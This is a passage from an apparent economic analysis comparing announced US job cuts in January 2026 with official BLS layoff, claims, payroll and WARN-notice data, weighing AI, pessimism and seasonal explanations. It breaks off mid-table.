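Without the cuts at UPS and Amazon, the January 2026 total would have been about 62,400. That is still a quarter more than in January 2025, but close to the average for a January since 2010.

This calculation shows how much two companies can change the count, but it is not a fair comparison between years, because other Januaries had large announcements too. Walmart's plan to close 269 stores accounted for 16,000 of the 75,114 cuts in January 2016, or 21%, and Macy's accounted for 22% of the total in January 2017. Removing the largest cases from 2026 but not from the other years makes 2026 look more ordinary than it was.

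A fairer test treats every year the same way. Challenger doesn't publish a full list of companies, but it gives totals for the leading industries, which usually contain the largest announcements. So the next table shows the total for each of the last four Januaries without the largest industry, and then without the two largest.

| January | Full total | Without the largest industry | Without the two largest |
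|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 102,943 | 61,114 | 48,114 |
| 2024 | 82,307 | 59,069 | 43,263 |
| 2025 | 49,795 | 42,307 | 35,888 |
| 2026 | 108,435 | 77,192 | 54,901 |

January 2026 has the highest figure in every column. With the two largest industries removed, its total is 14% higher than in January 2023, 27% higher than in January 2024 and 53% higher than in January 2025. That 53% increase is less than half the headline increase of 118%.

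Health care, which had the third-most job cuts of any industry in January 2026, accounts for much of what is left. If its total is overstated by 14,000, as suspected, the last figure for 2026 drops to about 41,000, below those for 2023 and 2024. The evidence that cuts were unusually widespread in January 2026 therefore depends partly on whether the health care total is right.

The table also helps explain why January 2025 was so low. Technology was the leading industry that month with only 7,488 cuts, so no single company can have contributed more than that. Comparing a month with no very large announcements to a month with two will show a big increase even if most employers behave the same way in both.

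### Seasonal adjustment

The BLS seasonally adjusts its layoff figures by using several years of data to estimate how much layoffs usually rise or fall in each month, and then removing that change. The official layoff figures for December 2025 and January 2026 show how much difference this makes.

| Layoffs and discharges | December 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All industries, unadjusted | 1,949,000 | 2,132,000 | +183,000 |
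| All industries, adjusted | 1,666,000 | 1,631,000 | −35,000 |
| Retail, unadjusted | 161,000 | 218,000 | +57,000 |
| Retail, adjusted | 127,000 | 128,000 | +1,000 |
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities, unadjusted | 302,000 | 376,000 | +74,000 |
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities, adjusted | 177,000 | 122,000 | −55,000 |

Employers laid off about 9% more people in January than in December, but the unadjusted and seasonally adjusted totals imply that layoffs normally rise by about 12% between those months. Because the increase was smaller than usual, the seasonally adjusted figure fell slightly. The BLS described it as little changed, and the January figures were preliminary.

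Retail and transportation, which do much of the holiday hiring, accounted for 131,000 of the unadjusted increase of 183,000 in layoffs. After seasonal adjustment, layoffs hardly changed in retail and fell in transportation, warehousing and utilities. Layoffs of holiday workers therefore make up a large part of the official January increase, but they barely affect Challenger's count.

Challenger doesn't adjust its figures for seasonal patterns, but the table of January totals allows a rough estimate of their effect. In the 16 earlier years with figures for both months, the median increase from December to January was 40%. A 40% increase in 2026 would have meant about 50,000 cuts, almost exactly the January 2025 total. By this measure, the time of year explains about 14,000 of the 73,000 additional cuts between December and January, or one in five.

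This estimate is much less reliable than the official adjustment because the increase has varied from nothing to 218%. A few large plans can obscure any seasonal pattern in Challenger's count, whereas JOLTS covers well over a million layoffs a month. But even an increase twice the usual size would explain less than half of the additional cuts.

The time of year can also explain the timing of many of the other cuts, but not why UPS, for example, needed fewer workers. It also can't explain why employers announced more than twice as many cuts in January 2026 as in January 2025, since the seasonal reasons for cutting jobs were much the same in both months.

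## What did the official data released in February 2026 show?

The government published its main labor figures on 5 and 11 February, and they describe different periods.

| Released | Figure | Period it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Job openings (JOLTS) | Last business day of December 2025 |
| 5 February | Hires, quits and layoffs (JOLTS) | All of December 2025 |
| 5 February | Initial jobless claims | Week ending 31 January 2026 |
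| 11 February | Payroll employment | Pay period including 12 January 2026 |
| 11 February | Unemployment rate | Week including 12 January 2026 |

UPS, Amazon, Dow and Pinterest announced their cuts between 27 and 29 January, about two weeks after the period the January jobs report covers. The February releases can therefore show the state of the labor market around the time of the announcements, but not their effects.

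### Openings and layoffs in December

Employers had 6.54 million job openings at the end of December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). This was 386,000 fewer than a month earlier, 966,000 fewer than a year earlier and the fewest since September 2020. The largest declines were in professional and business services (257,000), retail (195,000) and finance and insurance (120,000).

This is useful evidence for the pessimism explanation because openings measure how many people employers were trying to hire at the end of 2025, when Andy Challenger thought they had planned their January cuts. The BLS counts a job as open only if the employer is actively recruiting outsiders for it and the work could start within 30 days. An employer that expected a bad first quarter would probably have withdrawn such vacancies.

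But one month's fall is weak evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, noted that openings often move by hundreds of thousands from month to month, and its own job-postings data showed no significant deterioration through the end of January. Employers that hoped to use AI instead of hiring would also have withdrawn vacancies, so the fall is consistent with both explanations.

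Layoffs and discharges were little changed in December at 1.8 million, and their rate stayed at 1.1%. (The annual revision in March lowered the December number to 1,666,000.) Hires and quits hardly changed either. Layoffs rose by 103,000 in transportation, warehousing and utilities, but they fell in January, and seasonal adjustment is difficult in an industry that hires so many people for the holidays.

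### Jobless claims

Initial jobless claims rose by 22,000 to 231,000 in the week ending 31 January, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). Economists had expected 212,000. CNBC and Bloomberg's *US Jobless Claims Top All Estimates in Extremely Cold Week* (2026) both linked the increase to a winter storm.

The state figures fit that explanation. Before seasonal adjustment, claims rose by about 20,000, although the department's seasonal factors implied a fall of almost 4,000. Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey accounted for more than half of the increase. Claims rose by only 706 in Washington State, home of Amazon, and fell by 167 in Georgia, home of UPS. Little of the increase therefore came from the home states of the companies with the largest announcements, although few of the people affected by those companies' plans could have filed yet,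 and UPS's employees work all over the country.

The rise also looked large because claims had been unusually low earlier in January, between 199,000 and 210,000 a week. Samuel Tombs, chief US economist at the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, told Wallace that companies had hired fewer people than usual for the holidays and so had fewer to lay off afterward. The low claims were therefore not a sign of a stronger labor market. Seasonal adjustment removes the increase in claims that normally follows the holidays, so when that increase is smaller than usual, the adjusted number comes out too low.

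Claims were still at 227,000 in the first week of February but fell to 206,000 in the week ending 14 February, according to the Department of Labor. A storm would be expected to cause a temporary rise like this.

Mutikani (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who saw no sign of the layoffs that begin a recession. She also noted that large layoffs in 2025, including those at UPS and Amazon, had not noticeably raised jobless claims. After Amazon announced 14,000 cuts in October, weekly claims stayed between 192,000 and 237,000 through the end of January. Even if all 16,000 people in Amazon's January round had filed in the same week, they would have added only about 7% to that week's claims. Low claims are therefore good evidence against a general wave of layoffs, but they can't show whether a few companies carried out their planned layoffs.

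### The January jobs report

Employers added 130,000 jobs in January, and the unemployment rate was 4.3%, down from 4.4% in December but up from 4.0% a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) came out on 11 February, five days late because of the government shutdown. Economists had expected about 75,000 jobs. Private employers added 172,000 jobs by the official count, while the payroll company ADP had estimated 22,000.

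Health care added 82,000 jobs, social assistance 42,000 and construction 33,000. The federal government lost 34,000, financial activities 22,000, information 12,000 and transportation and warehousing 11,200. Some of the federal losses came from employees who had accepted an offer in 2025 to resign later and were now leaving the payroll.

The unemployment figures, which come from a separate survey of households, showed no sign of a surge in job losses by mid-January. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 134,000 to 2.2 million. The number of unemployed people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one rose by 41,000, a small change for this survey.

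The BLS also noted that the storms had no discernible effect on national employment or unemployment, because most of the bad weather came after the survey period. The storm that probably raised jobless claims therefore doesn't affect the comparison between the Challenger report and the jobs report.

### The benchmark revision

The same release made 2025 look much worse. The yearly benchmark revision, which corrects the BLS's sample-based estimates against tax records, lowered the employment estimate for March 2025 by 898,000.

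That number includes error that had built up before 2025, because the old estimates started to drift away from the tax records in 2024, so it is not the reduction in job growth for 2025. In the next table, the December 2024 row is the BLS level for January 2025 minus that month's change.

| | Previous estimate | Revised estimate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jobs in December 2024 | 158,942,000 | 158,316,000 | −626,000 |
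| Jobs in March 2025 | 159,275,000 | 158,377,000 | −898,000 |
| Jobs in December 2025 | 159,526,000 | 158,497,000 | −1,029,000 |
| Growth during 2025 | 584,000 | 181,000 | −403,000 |

Job growth in 2025 averaged 15,000 a month, compared with about 400,000 during the hiring boom of 2021 to 2023, according to OPB's *US job openings fall to 6.5 million, fewest since 2020* (2026). In March the BLS revised its estimate for December 2025 from a gain of 48,000 jobs to a loss of 17,000, which lowers the year's growth to 116,000.

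KSL's *The US economy added a stronger-than-expected 130,000 jobs last month* (2026), a CNN report, said the downward revision was the second-largest in records going back to 1979, before seasonal adjustment. It listed the most likely causes as falling response rates, poor estimates of jobs at new and closed businesses, and misreporting, such as employers counting contract workers as employees, none of which involves layoffs. The revision shows that employers had been creating few jobs for longer than previously thought, so their caution in January 2026 was not new.

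The revision also slightly weakens one argument against the AI explanation. Oxford Economics had argued in January that AI was not replacing many workers, since productivity growth was generally not accelerating. If 0.6% fewer people produced the same output, output per worker was about 0.6% higher than the earlier figures implied. The Job Hopper's *Jobs Report* quotes Talmon Joseph Smith of The New York Times making a similar point about productivity. But the revision is hardly evidence that AI replaced workers, because it corrects a count of jobs and doesn't show how companies managed with fewer people.

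### How economists read the release

The release supported both optimistic and pessimistic readings, since job growth was steady in January but much weaker in 2025 than first reported. Fortune (2026) described it as vindication for economists who had stayed optimistic, such as Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in *January saw steady job growth, but revisions show a much weaker 2025* (2026) that the revision was the big story. These readings are compatible, because a labor market can improve after a very bad year.

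The disagreement about January was harder to resolve. Haver Analytics' *January Employment Report* (2026) acknowledged that health care and social assistance accounted for nearly all of January's job gain, but also cited improvement in other sectors. Construction had added 65,000 jobs in three months, business services had grown for a third month, and manufacturing had gained 5,000 jobs after 13 monthly declines. The report also cited an increase of 528,000 in employment in the household survey, but this is weak evidence because the BLS's guide says a change in that survey has to be about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

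Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, was more doubtful. In a speech on 23 February, he pointed out that almost all of the new jobs were in health care and social assistance, and worried that the report might contain "more noise than signal", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Market noise kept the mortgage outlook on edge into the March meeting* (2026). One of his reasons was the high number of announced layoffs.

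Waller's comparison is correct but makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. The net gain of 130,000 jobs includes a loss of 42,000 government jobs. Private employers outside health care and social assistance added about 48,500 jobs, a modest increase.

His concern about noise is better founded. The BLS treats a monthly payroll change as statistically significant if it is at least about 122,000, and January's gain only just met that threshold. Weak holiday hiring may also have raised the gain, as it had lowered jobless claims. Lydia DePillis of The New York Times, quoted in The Job Hopper, explained that the seasonally adjusted figure would look stronger if employers laid off fewer seasonal workers than usual in January. Tombs doubted that the jump would last, and thought the next week's claims suggested that the labor market was still as subdued as in 2025 (*Weekly Jobless Claims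 Stay Elevated, Suggesting Job Growth Remains Weak*).

Waller did take the January gain seriously. He had wanted an interest-rate cut in January, but Fortune (2026) reported that he now thought the Fed might skip one in March if the next jobs report was similarly good. That report was weaker, partly because health care workers were on strike.

### How the January figure changed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate for January slightly on 6 March, then raised it to 160,000 on 3 April.

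| Change in jobs, January 2026 | Estimate of 11 February | Estimate of 6 March | Estimate of 3 April |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All nonfarm employers | +130,000 | +126,000 | +160,000 |
| Health care and social assistance | +123,500 | +116,400 | +106,900 |
| Construction | +33,000 | +48,000 | +45,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −11,200 | −12,400 | +22,600 |
| Information | −12,000 | −19,000 | −27,000 |
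| Financial activities | −22,000 | −30,000 | −39,000 |
| Government | −42,000 | −20,000 | −20,000 |

The estimate for transportation and warehousing rose by 35,000 jobs between March and April, about as much as the total did. Employ America (2026), a research group, warned against reading much into the April revision because the unadjusted level of January employment had risen only slightly. Most of the change therefore probably came from new seasonal factors rather than new information from employers. Seasonal factors matter a great deal in this industry because it hires for the holidays.

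The April estimate showed that January's job growth was less dependent on health care than first reported, but not more widespread. The BLS publishes a diffusion index for 250 private industries, in which a reading above 50 means more industries added jobs than lost them. The January reading fell from 55.0 in the first estimate to 51.6 in the third, even though the estimated number of new jobs rose.

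In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) compared the bureau's employment estimates for March 2026 with tax records and found them only 79,000 too high overall. But they were too low in some industries, by 135,100 in transportation and warehousing, 87,000 in information and 85,000 in financial activities. The estimates are due to be revised again in February 2027, when the benchmark is final.

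### Low hiring and low firing

Economists describe the labor market of early 2026 as "low-hire, low-fire", meaning that employers keep the workers they have but recruit few new ones. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* attributes this to growing caution. In December, hires equaled 3.3% of total employment and layoffs 1.1%.

Payrolls can shrink in such a market without any increase in layoffs. Employers made 5,293,000 hires in December, and 5,251,000 people left their jobs for any reason, so employment grew by only 42,000 on this measure. If employers had hired 5% fewer people and departures had stayed the same, employment would have fallen by about 223,000. Conversely, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that payrolls grew in early 2026 despite weak hiring because departures had fallen even faster than hires.

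Low layoffs do little to help people who are looking for work. Unemployed people outnumbered job openings by almost a million at the end of 2025, the widest gap outside the pandemic since 2017, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* found that about a quarter of unemployed people in December had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share in nearly four years. Young people have particular trouble finding a first job. Fewer openings also give people with jobs less chance to move to a better one and less leverage to ask for a raise.

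Slow hiring also makes each layoff harder on the worker, which the number of announced cuts doesn't reflect. Someone who loses a job when employers are hiring freely may soon find another, but in early 2026 the same person could be out of work for months.

Unemployment stayed fairly low partly because fewer people were looking for work. Anton Cheremukhin of the Dallas Fed estimated that the economy needed as many as 250,000 new jobs a month in 2023 to keep the unemployment rate from rising, but only 30,000 by mid-2025, as immigration declined (Wiseman, 2026, *130,000 jobs added in January while labor revisions cut hundreds of thousands*). Growth of 15,000 jobs a month was below even that level, which fits the gradual rise in unemployment during the year.

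Economists disagreed about how unusual this was. The Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) found the combination historically unusual but probably a continuation of long-term trends. The Dallas Fed objected that national averages hide a divide between workers with jobs, who were well protected after adjusting for structural trends, and unemployed people, who faced less hiring and more firing. The “low-hire, low-fire” label may therefore be too reassuring for people whose employment is least secure.

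### Evidence for the three explanations

None of these figures shows why employers ended jobs. JOLTS separates people who quit from people whose employers ended their jobs, and the household survey separates job losers from job leavers. States sometimes comment on changes in jobless claims, but they name the industries involved rather than the causes. Nebraska, for example, attributed a rise of about 2,000 claims in late January to layoffs in manufacturing. The official data can support an explanation only indirectly, by showing where and when employment changed.

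AI could be behind some of the losses in information and financial activities, where much of the work is done on computers. The revised January figures strengthen that possibility, since they put the losses in the two industries at 66,000. But the preliminary benchmark casts doubt on whether employment there was shrinking. By March 2026 the BLS estimated that financial activities had lost 77,000 jobs since May 2025, but tax records then showed 85,000 more jobs in the industry than it had estimated. The benchmark doesn't show which months were wrong, so the January loss may still be real, but that loss is poor evidence that AI was cutting jobs.

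The transportation figures are also poor evidence of UPS's cuts. Estimates showed the industry losing 139,000 jobs between February 2025 and March 2026, but the preliminary benchmark would restore almost all of them. UPS did eliminate tens of thousands of positions in 2025, so other employers must have added more jobs than the estimates suggested.

The data support pessimism mainly as an explanation for weak hiring. Economists told Mutikani that tariffs had made businesses uncertain and that the spread of AI had left them unsure how many people they would need. Waller said in a statement published on 30 January that employers' reluctance to hire indicated "considerable doubt about future employment growth", and that he had heard of planned layoffs for 2026 in several meetings (Federal Reserve, 2026). He was arguing for lower interest rates and had reason to stress weakness, but his remark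 about layoffs is evidence of planned cuts from outside the Challenger report. It doesn't show whether those employers expected a bad year or had some other reason for the cuts.

Health care was still growing, although pessimism explains its announced cuts better than it explains those at UPS. Hospitals alone added 18,000 jobs in January, according to the first estimate, while Challenger counted 17,107 planned cuts in health care and health products.

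Seasonal effects may explain part of the contrast between the worst January for announced job cuts since 2009 and a surprisingly good jobs report. Employers tend to announce more cuts in January, which raises Challenger's total because it isn't seasonally adjusted. Weak holiday hiring probably left fewer temporary workers to dismiss, which lowered seasonally adjusted jobless claims in the official data and may have raised the estimate of new jobs.

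## Why did announced cuts double while measured layoffs did not?

The fairest way to compare Challenger's announced cuts with JOLTS layoffs and discharges is to use unadjusted figures for the same month of each year, since Challenger doesn't seasonally adjust its count.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Announced job cuts | 49,795 | 108,435 | +118% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 2,245,000 | 2,132,000 | −5% |
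| Announced cuts relative to layoffs | 2.2% | 5.1% | |

Announced cuts are so few compared with layoffs that they could double without noticeably raising the layoff total. Even if every employer had carried out its announced cuts in the month it announced them, the additional 58,640 cuts in January 2026 would have raised layoffs by only 2.6%, and a modest fall in other layoffs could have hidden that. Overall, layoffs fell by 113,000 from January 2025. Retailers accounted for 95,000 of that fall, probably because they had hired fewer people for the holidays.

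January's 5.1% was also fairly ordinary. In 2025, employers announced 1,206,374 cuts and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, laid off or discharged 21.2 million people, so announced cuts equaled 5.7% of layoffs and discharges for the year. The January figure doesn't mean that announced cuts made up 5% of that month's layoffs, because the largest plans came out in the last week of the month and few of the people affected can have left by the end of it.

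### What the survey could detect

JOLTS samples about 21,000 workplaces, so its estimates contain sampling error. A change in total layoffs between December and January had to be at least 237,000 to be statistically significant at 90% confidence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). The estimated change, after seasonal adjustment, was a fall of 35,000, which is too small to support the statement by Indeed's Hiring Lab that layoffs had "decreased slightly".

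All the cuts in the Challenger report came to less than half of the smallest change that the survey could distinguish from chance. Even if UPS, Amazon and every other employer had made their cuts immediately, the effect would have been too small to detect.

The comparison with January 2025 has the same weakness. Unadjusted layoffs fell by 113,000 over the year, but in its tables for February the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the smallest statistically significant change at 219,000. A few weeks later, the bureau raised its January 2026 estimate by 35,000, which reduced the fall to 78,000. Such revisions are routine. In March the bureau had lowered its estimate of December's layoffs by 96,000, nearly as many as all the cuts that Challenger counted in January.

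At the confidence level the BLS uses, the first January figures rule out an increase of more than about 200,000 layoffs from December, but they are too imprecise to show whether layoffs rose by 50,000 or 100,000.

### Layoffs by industry

The next table pairs the three industries with the most announced cuts with the closest BLS industries. The layoffs are seasonally adjusted.

| BLS industry | Announced cuts, closest Challenger industry | Layoffs, December | Layoffs, January | Change | Minimum significant change |
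|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities | 31,243 | 177,000 | 122,000 | −55,000 | 33,000 |
| Information | 22,291 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Health care and social assistance | 17,107 | 163,000 | 167,000 | +4,000 | 54,000 |
| All industries | 108,435 | 1,666,000 | 1,631,000 | −35,000 | 237,000 |

Transportation was the only industry with a statistically significant change in layoffs in January, and they fell in the same month that UPS announced up to 30,000 cuts. The fall reversed most of a one-month spike in December, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated at 103,000 and later revised to 70,000. Layoffs were still 15,000 above their November level, so the fall doesn't show that delivery companies were holding on to their staff. Even if UPS had dismissed 30,000 people in January, the effect on the industry's layoffs would have been slightly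 below the 33,000 needed for statistical significance.

By contrast, unadjusted layoffs in transportation rose to 376,000 in January 2026. That was 61,000 more than a year earlier, well above the 34,000 the BLS required for a statistically significant change. UPS announced its new plan too late in the month to explain the increase. The end of holiday work is a more likely reason, since hiring in the industry had been unusually strong in December. By February, the difference from a year earlier had shrunk to 9,000.

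The information industry, which covers software, media and telecommunications, is a poor match for Challenger's technology category. Challenger must have put Amazon's 16,000 cuts under technology, because its retail total of 3,193 is too small to include them. The BLS classifies workplaces by what they do and may well count layoffs at Amazon's offices in another industry, so an unchanged figure for information is not evidence about Amazon. The January figure was also provisional, and the bureau later raised it from 42,000 to 50,000.

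Measured layoffs in health care barely changed. The survey would have missed all 17,107 announced cuts, so it can't show whether Challenger miscounted the jobs at Trinity Health.

### From a planned cut to a layoff

Much of the difference between the two counts comes from timing. JOLTS counts people in the month they leave the payroll. Amazon announced its cuts on 28 January, and 60 days' notice, the minimum under the WARN Act, would have kept the affected US staff employed until at least 29 March. Pinterest allowed until the end of September to complete its cuts, and UPS planned to eliminate its positions during 2026.

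UPS also planned to do this without layoffs. A part-time sorter who leaves UPS for another job counts as a quit in JOLTS, and a driver who takes a buyout and retires counts under other separations. If UPS then leaves their positions empty, the only other effect on the survey is fewer hires. UPS could therefore complete its plan without adding any layoffs to the official count.

This effect was large in the federal government in October 2025, when 64,000 people left federal jobs after many employees had accepted an offer to resign. The BLS recorded 29,000 of these departures as quits, 27,000 as other separations and only 8,000 as layoffs or discharges. Challenger had counted the government's plans as job cuts months earlier.

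Some companies also cut fewer jobs than they announce. UPS and Pinterest both announced upper limits on their cuts, and if UPS eliminates 25,000 positions instead of 30,000, Challenger's January total will probably stay 5,000 too high.

JOLTS also excludes job cuts abroad, because it covers only workplaces in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. It would not count a layoff at a Dow site in Germany, for example, although Challenger probably counted Dow's cuts worldwide.

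All of these differences make announced cuts larger than the layoffs that follow. Small employers have the opposite effect, because together they lay off many people without announcing it.

| Size of private workplace | Layoffs, January 2025 | Layoffs, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 50 employees | 1,039,000 | 910,000 | −129,000 |
| 50 to 4,999 employees | 1,109,000 | 1,143,000 | +34,000 |
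| 5,000 or more employees | 34,000 | 22,000 | −12,000 |

Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees made 44% of private-sector layoffs in January 2026, and those with at least 5,000 made 1%. The whole decline in layoffs since January 2025 came from workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, while layoffs at all larger workplaces combined rose by 22,000. That rise is too small to mean much in a sample survey, but the table shows how layoffs can fall nationally while large companies announce more cuts. The table measures size by site, not by company, so a UPS depot with 40 workers belongs in the first row, and small companies' share of layoffs is lower than 44%.

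JOLTS also includes people employers dismiss and then replace. A restaurant that fires a cook and hires another the next day has discharged one worker but cut no jobs. Hotels and restaurants laid off or discharged 172,000 people in January, after seasonal adjustment, and hired 917,000.

The January jobs report could also be positive despite many job cuts, because payroll employment is a net figure. In the JOLTS data, employers hired 5,294,000 people that month and 5,105,000 left or lost their jobs, including 1.6 million who were laid off or discharged, so employment grew by 189,000.

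### WARN notices

WARN notices fall between an announcement and a layoff, and they leave out ordinary attrition. Unlike Challenger's published totals, they let researchers tell exactly where the layoffs will happen, because they include company names and addresses, as the Cleveland Fed's *Layoffs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) pointed out.

January's layoff notices support Challenger's finding that employers were planning many more cuts than in December. The *RPLS US Jobs Report* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, lists 33,200 workers who received notice in January, up from 15,000 in December. The number of employers filing notices rose from 218 to 358.

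The number of workers notified rose by 121%, while Challenger's total rose by 205%. UPS can account for the entire difference. Without UPS's 30,000 cuts, Challenger's total would also have risen by 121%, from 35,553 to 78,435. The exact match is a coincidence, but one would expect Challenger's total to rise faster because the largest plan it included involved no layoffs.

Revelio Labs counts Amazon as a retailer, and it attributed the high number of notices in retail mainly to Amazon's layoffs at the end of the month. In manufacturing, it named the meat company Tyson Foods and the tire maker Yokohama Rubber. But Amazon's layoffs can't explain why 140 more employers filed notices in January than in December. This is some of the best evidence that the January increase went beyond a few famous companies. It would be stronger if Revelio had compared the month with earlier Januaries, because notices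 usually rise in January.

WARN notices also miss most layoffs. They cover between 1% and 6% of the JOLTS total, according to Revelio Labs' *Warning Layoffs Ahead*, and the 33,200 workers notified in January equaled 1.6% of that month's layoffs. Like the increase in announced cuts, the increase of 18,200 in workers notified is not visible in JOLTS.

### How well do notices and announcements predict layoffs?

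A measure that covers few layoffs can still help predict the total if large and small employers tend to cut jobs at the same times. The most thorough test is *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, by Krolikowski and Lunsford, two economists at the Cleveland Fed. They collected about 75,000 WARN notices from 33 states, going back to the 1990s in many large states, and added up the workers affected in each state and month.

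Researchers found that when more workers in a state received layoff notices, initial jobless claims and the unemployment rate tended to rise afterward. Nationally, the number of workers notified moved closely with JOLTS layoffs. It also improved forecasts of the unemployment rate in a test that approximated the information forecasters would have had at the time. The notices are also timely, with a first count for each month ready about two weeks after the month ends.

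Advance layoff notices give only a short warning. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator* found the strongest relationship at one month, and an earlier version, *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting*, found it at one and two months. This fits the 60-day notice period. If the January notices were the start of a broader increase, that increase should have been visible by March.

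The evidence for Challenger's own count is weaker. Menzie Chinn's test of past announcements had led him to expect more layoffs going into 2026, but they rose by less than 1%, from 5,217,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 5,258,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the latest seasonally adjusted figures.

The announcements of October 2025 were an even worse guide to layoffs. Employers announced 153,074 cuts that month, far more than in January, but average monthly layoffs fell from 1,846,000 in August through October to 1,662,000 in November through January. This one case doesn't refute Chinn's result.

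### Did the layoffs come later?

The cuts employers announced in January could have had at most a small effect on layoffs in the following months. Excluding UPS, they totaled about 78,000. If employers had made all of those cuts within three months, in the US and through dismissals, they would have raised monthly layoffs by 26,000, or about 1.5%.

The unadjusted figures for February to April show little change from a year earlier.

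| Layoffs and discharges | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February | 1,600,000 | 1,469,000 | −131,000 |
| March | 1,265,000 | 1,548,000 | +283,000 |
| April | 1,668,000 | 1,549,000 | −119,000 |
| Three months | 4,533,000 | 4,566,000 | +33,000 |

Only the March increase in layoffs, of more than a fifth, was significant. Announced cuts fell by 78% over the same period, from 275,240 in March 2025 to 60,620 in March 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for March. In January, by contrast, announcements had doubled while layoffs changed little. The firm attributed the high March 2025 figure to a wave of federal cuts, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 7,000 federal layoffs and discharges that month.

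The March increase also looks large because seasonally adjusted layoffs in March 2025 were the lowest of any month that year. Adjusted monthly layoffs rose briefly in 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' April release.

| Seasonally adjusted layoffs, 2026 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All industries | 1,660,000 | 1,714,000 | 1,884,000 | 1,692,000 |
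| Professional and business services | 411,000 | 428,000 | 561,000 | 449,000 |
| Information | 50,000 | 53,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Private workplaces with 5,000 or more employees | 17,000 | 18,000 | 39,000 | 28,000 |

Neither the rise in March nor the fall in April reached the 237,000 needed for statistical significance, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered the April total by another 25,000. More than three quarters of the March rise came from professional and business services. This group includes many corporate head offices, so it could include some of Amazon's layoffs, but the rise of 133,000 was about eight times the number of job cuts Amazon had announced.

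The layoff rate at the largest workplaces doubled in March, from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the BLS treated the increase as significant in its first estimate. These workplaces laid off 67,000 people in March and April combined, compared with 35,000 in January and February. The timing fits the end of notice periods that large companies began in late January, but the survey doesn't name employers, and companies that announced cuts in February could also have contributed. Since these workplaces account for so few layoffs, even a doubling had little effect on the national total.

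Layoffs in information rose more steadily. In April, before seasonal adjustment, they were 25,000 higher than a year earlier, an increase the Bureau of Labor Statistics found significant. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that the industry's layoff rate had increased more than any other's over the year to March, from 1.3% to 2.4%, although the BLS has since revised the March rate to 2.2%. Layoffs caused by AI would be likely to appear early in this industry, which includes many software and media companies. But the January announcements can't be the main reason for the trend, because seasonally adjusted layoffs had already risen from 29,000 in January 2025 to 42,000 in December.

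Some of January's plans were due to take longer than three months, so their effects could have come after April, but none were visible in the national total by September. Layoffs that month were 223,000 lower than in September 2025, before seasonal adjustment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics classed the decrease as significant.

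## Which explanation fits the rest of 2026?

The three explanations for January's cuts imply different outcomes for the months that followed. If AI was the main cause, employers should have continued to blame it for a growing number of cuts, and those cuts should have been in work that AI can do. If employers were pessimistic about 2026 and had good reason to be, cuts should have spread to more industries and unemployment should have risen. If January's total came mostly from the time of year or a few large announcements, later monthly totals should have been lower.

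Low job-cut totals later in 2026 wouldn't prove that employers had been confident in January, because they can expect a bad year and then have a decent one. Those totals are better evidence of whether January started a wave of layoffs.

### Monthly totals after January

The totals through August come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). The AI figure for February comes from FXStreet (2026), and the AI figures for October and November come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The September figures are differences between Challenger's running totals for the year.

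| 2026 | All cuts | AI cuts | AI share | Cuts for other reasons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7.0% | 100,811 |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 9.7% | 43,627 |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25.3% | 45,279 |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 25.8% | 61,897 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 39.8% | 58,427 |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 30.6% | 31,820 |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 32.8% | 22,459 |
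| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 6.5% | 49,419 |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9.2% | 39,320 |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% | 42,729 |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% | 54,329 |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% | 550,117 |

No later month reached January's total, although May came close. From February to November employers announced about 58,400 cuts a month, a little over half of January's number. The difference is larger for cuts that employers attributed to something other than AI. January had 100,811 of these, and no later month had more than 62,000.

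Employers outside government announced slightly fewer cuts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though January's total had more than doubled. Government employers announced 2,270 cuts in the quarter, against 279,445 a year earlier, according to CFO Dive. Subtracting those from the quarterly totals leaves 215,092 cuts in 2026 and 217,607 in 2025. In the March report, Blumenfeld quotes Andy Challenger as saying that, without the federal layoffs, announcements were "closely following the pattern of 2025".

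The industry figures show where the January surge came from. The next table compares January with the average for the following ten months, using the year-to-date totals Blumenfeld gives in the November report.

| Industry | January | Monthly average, February to November |
|---|---:|---:|
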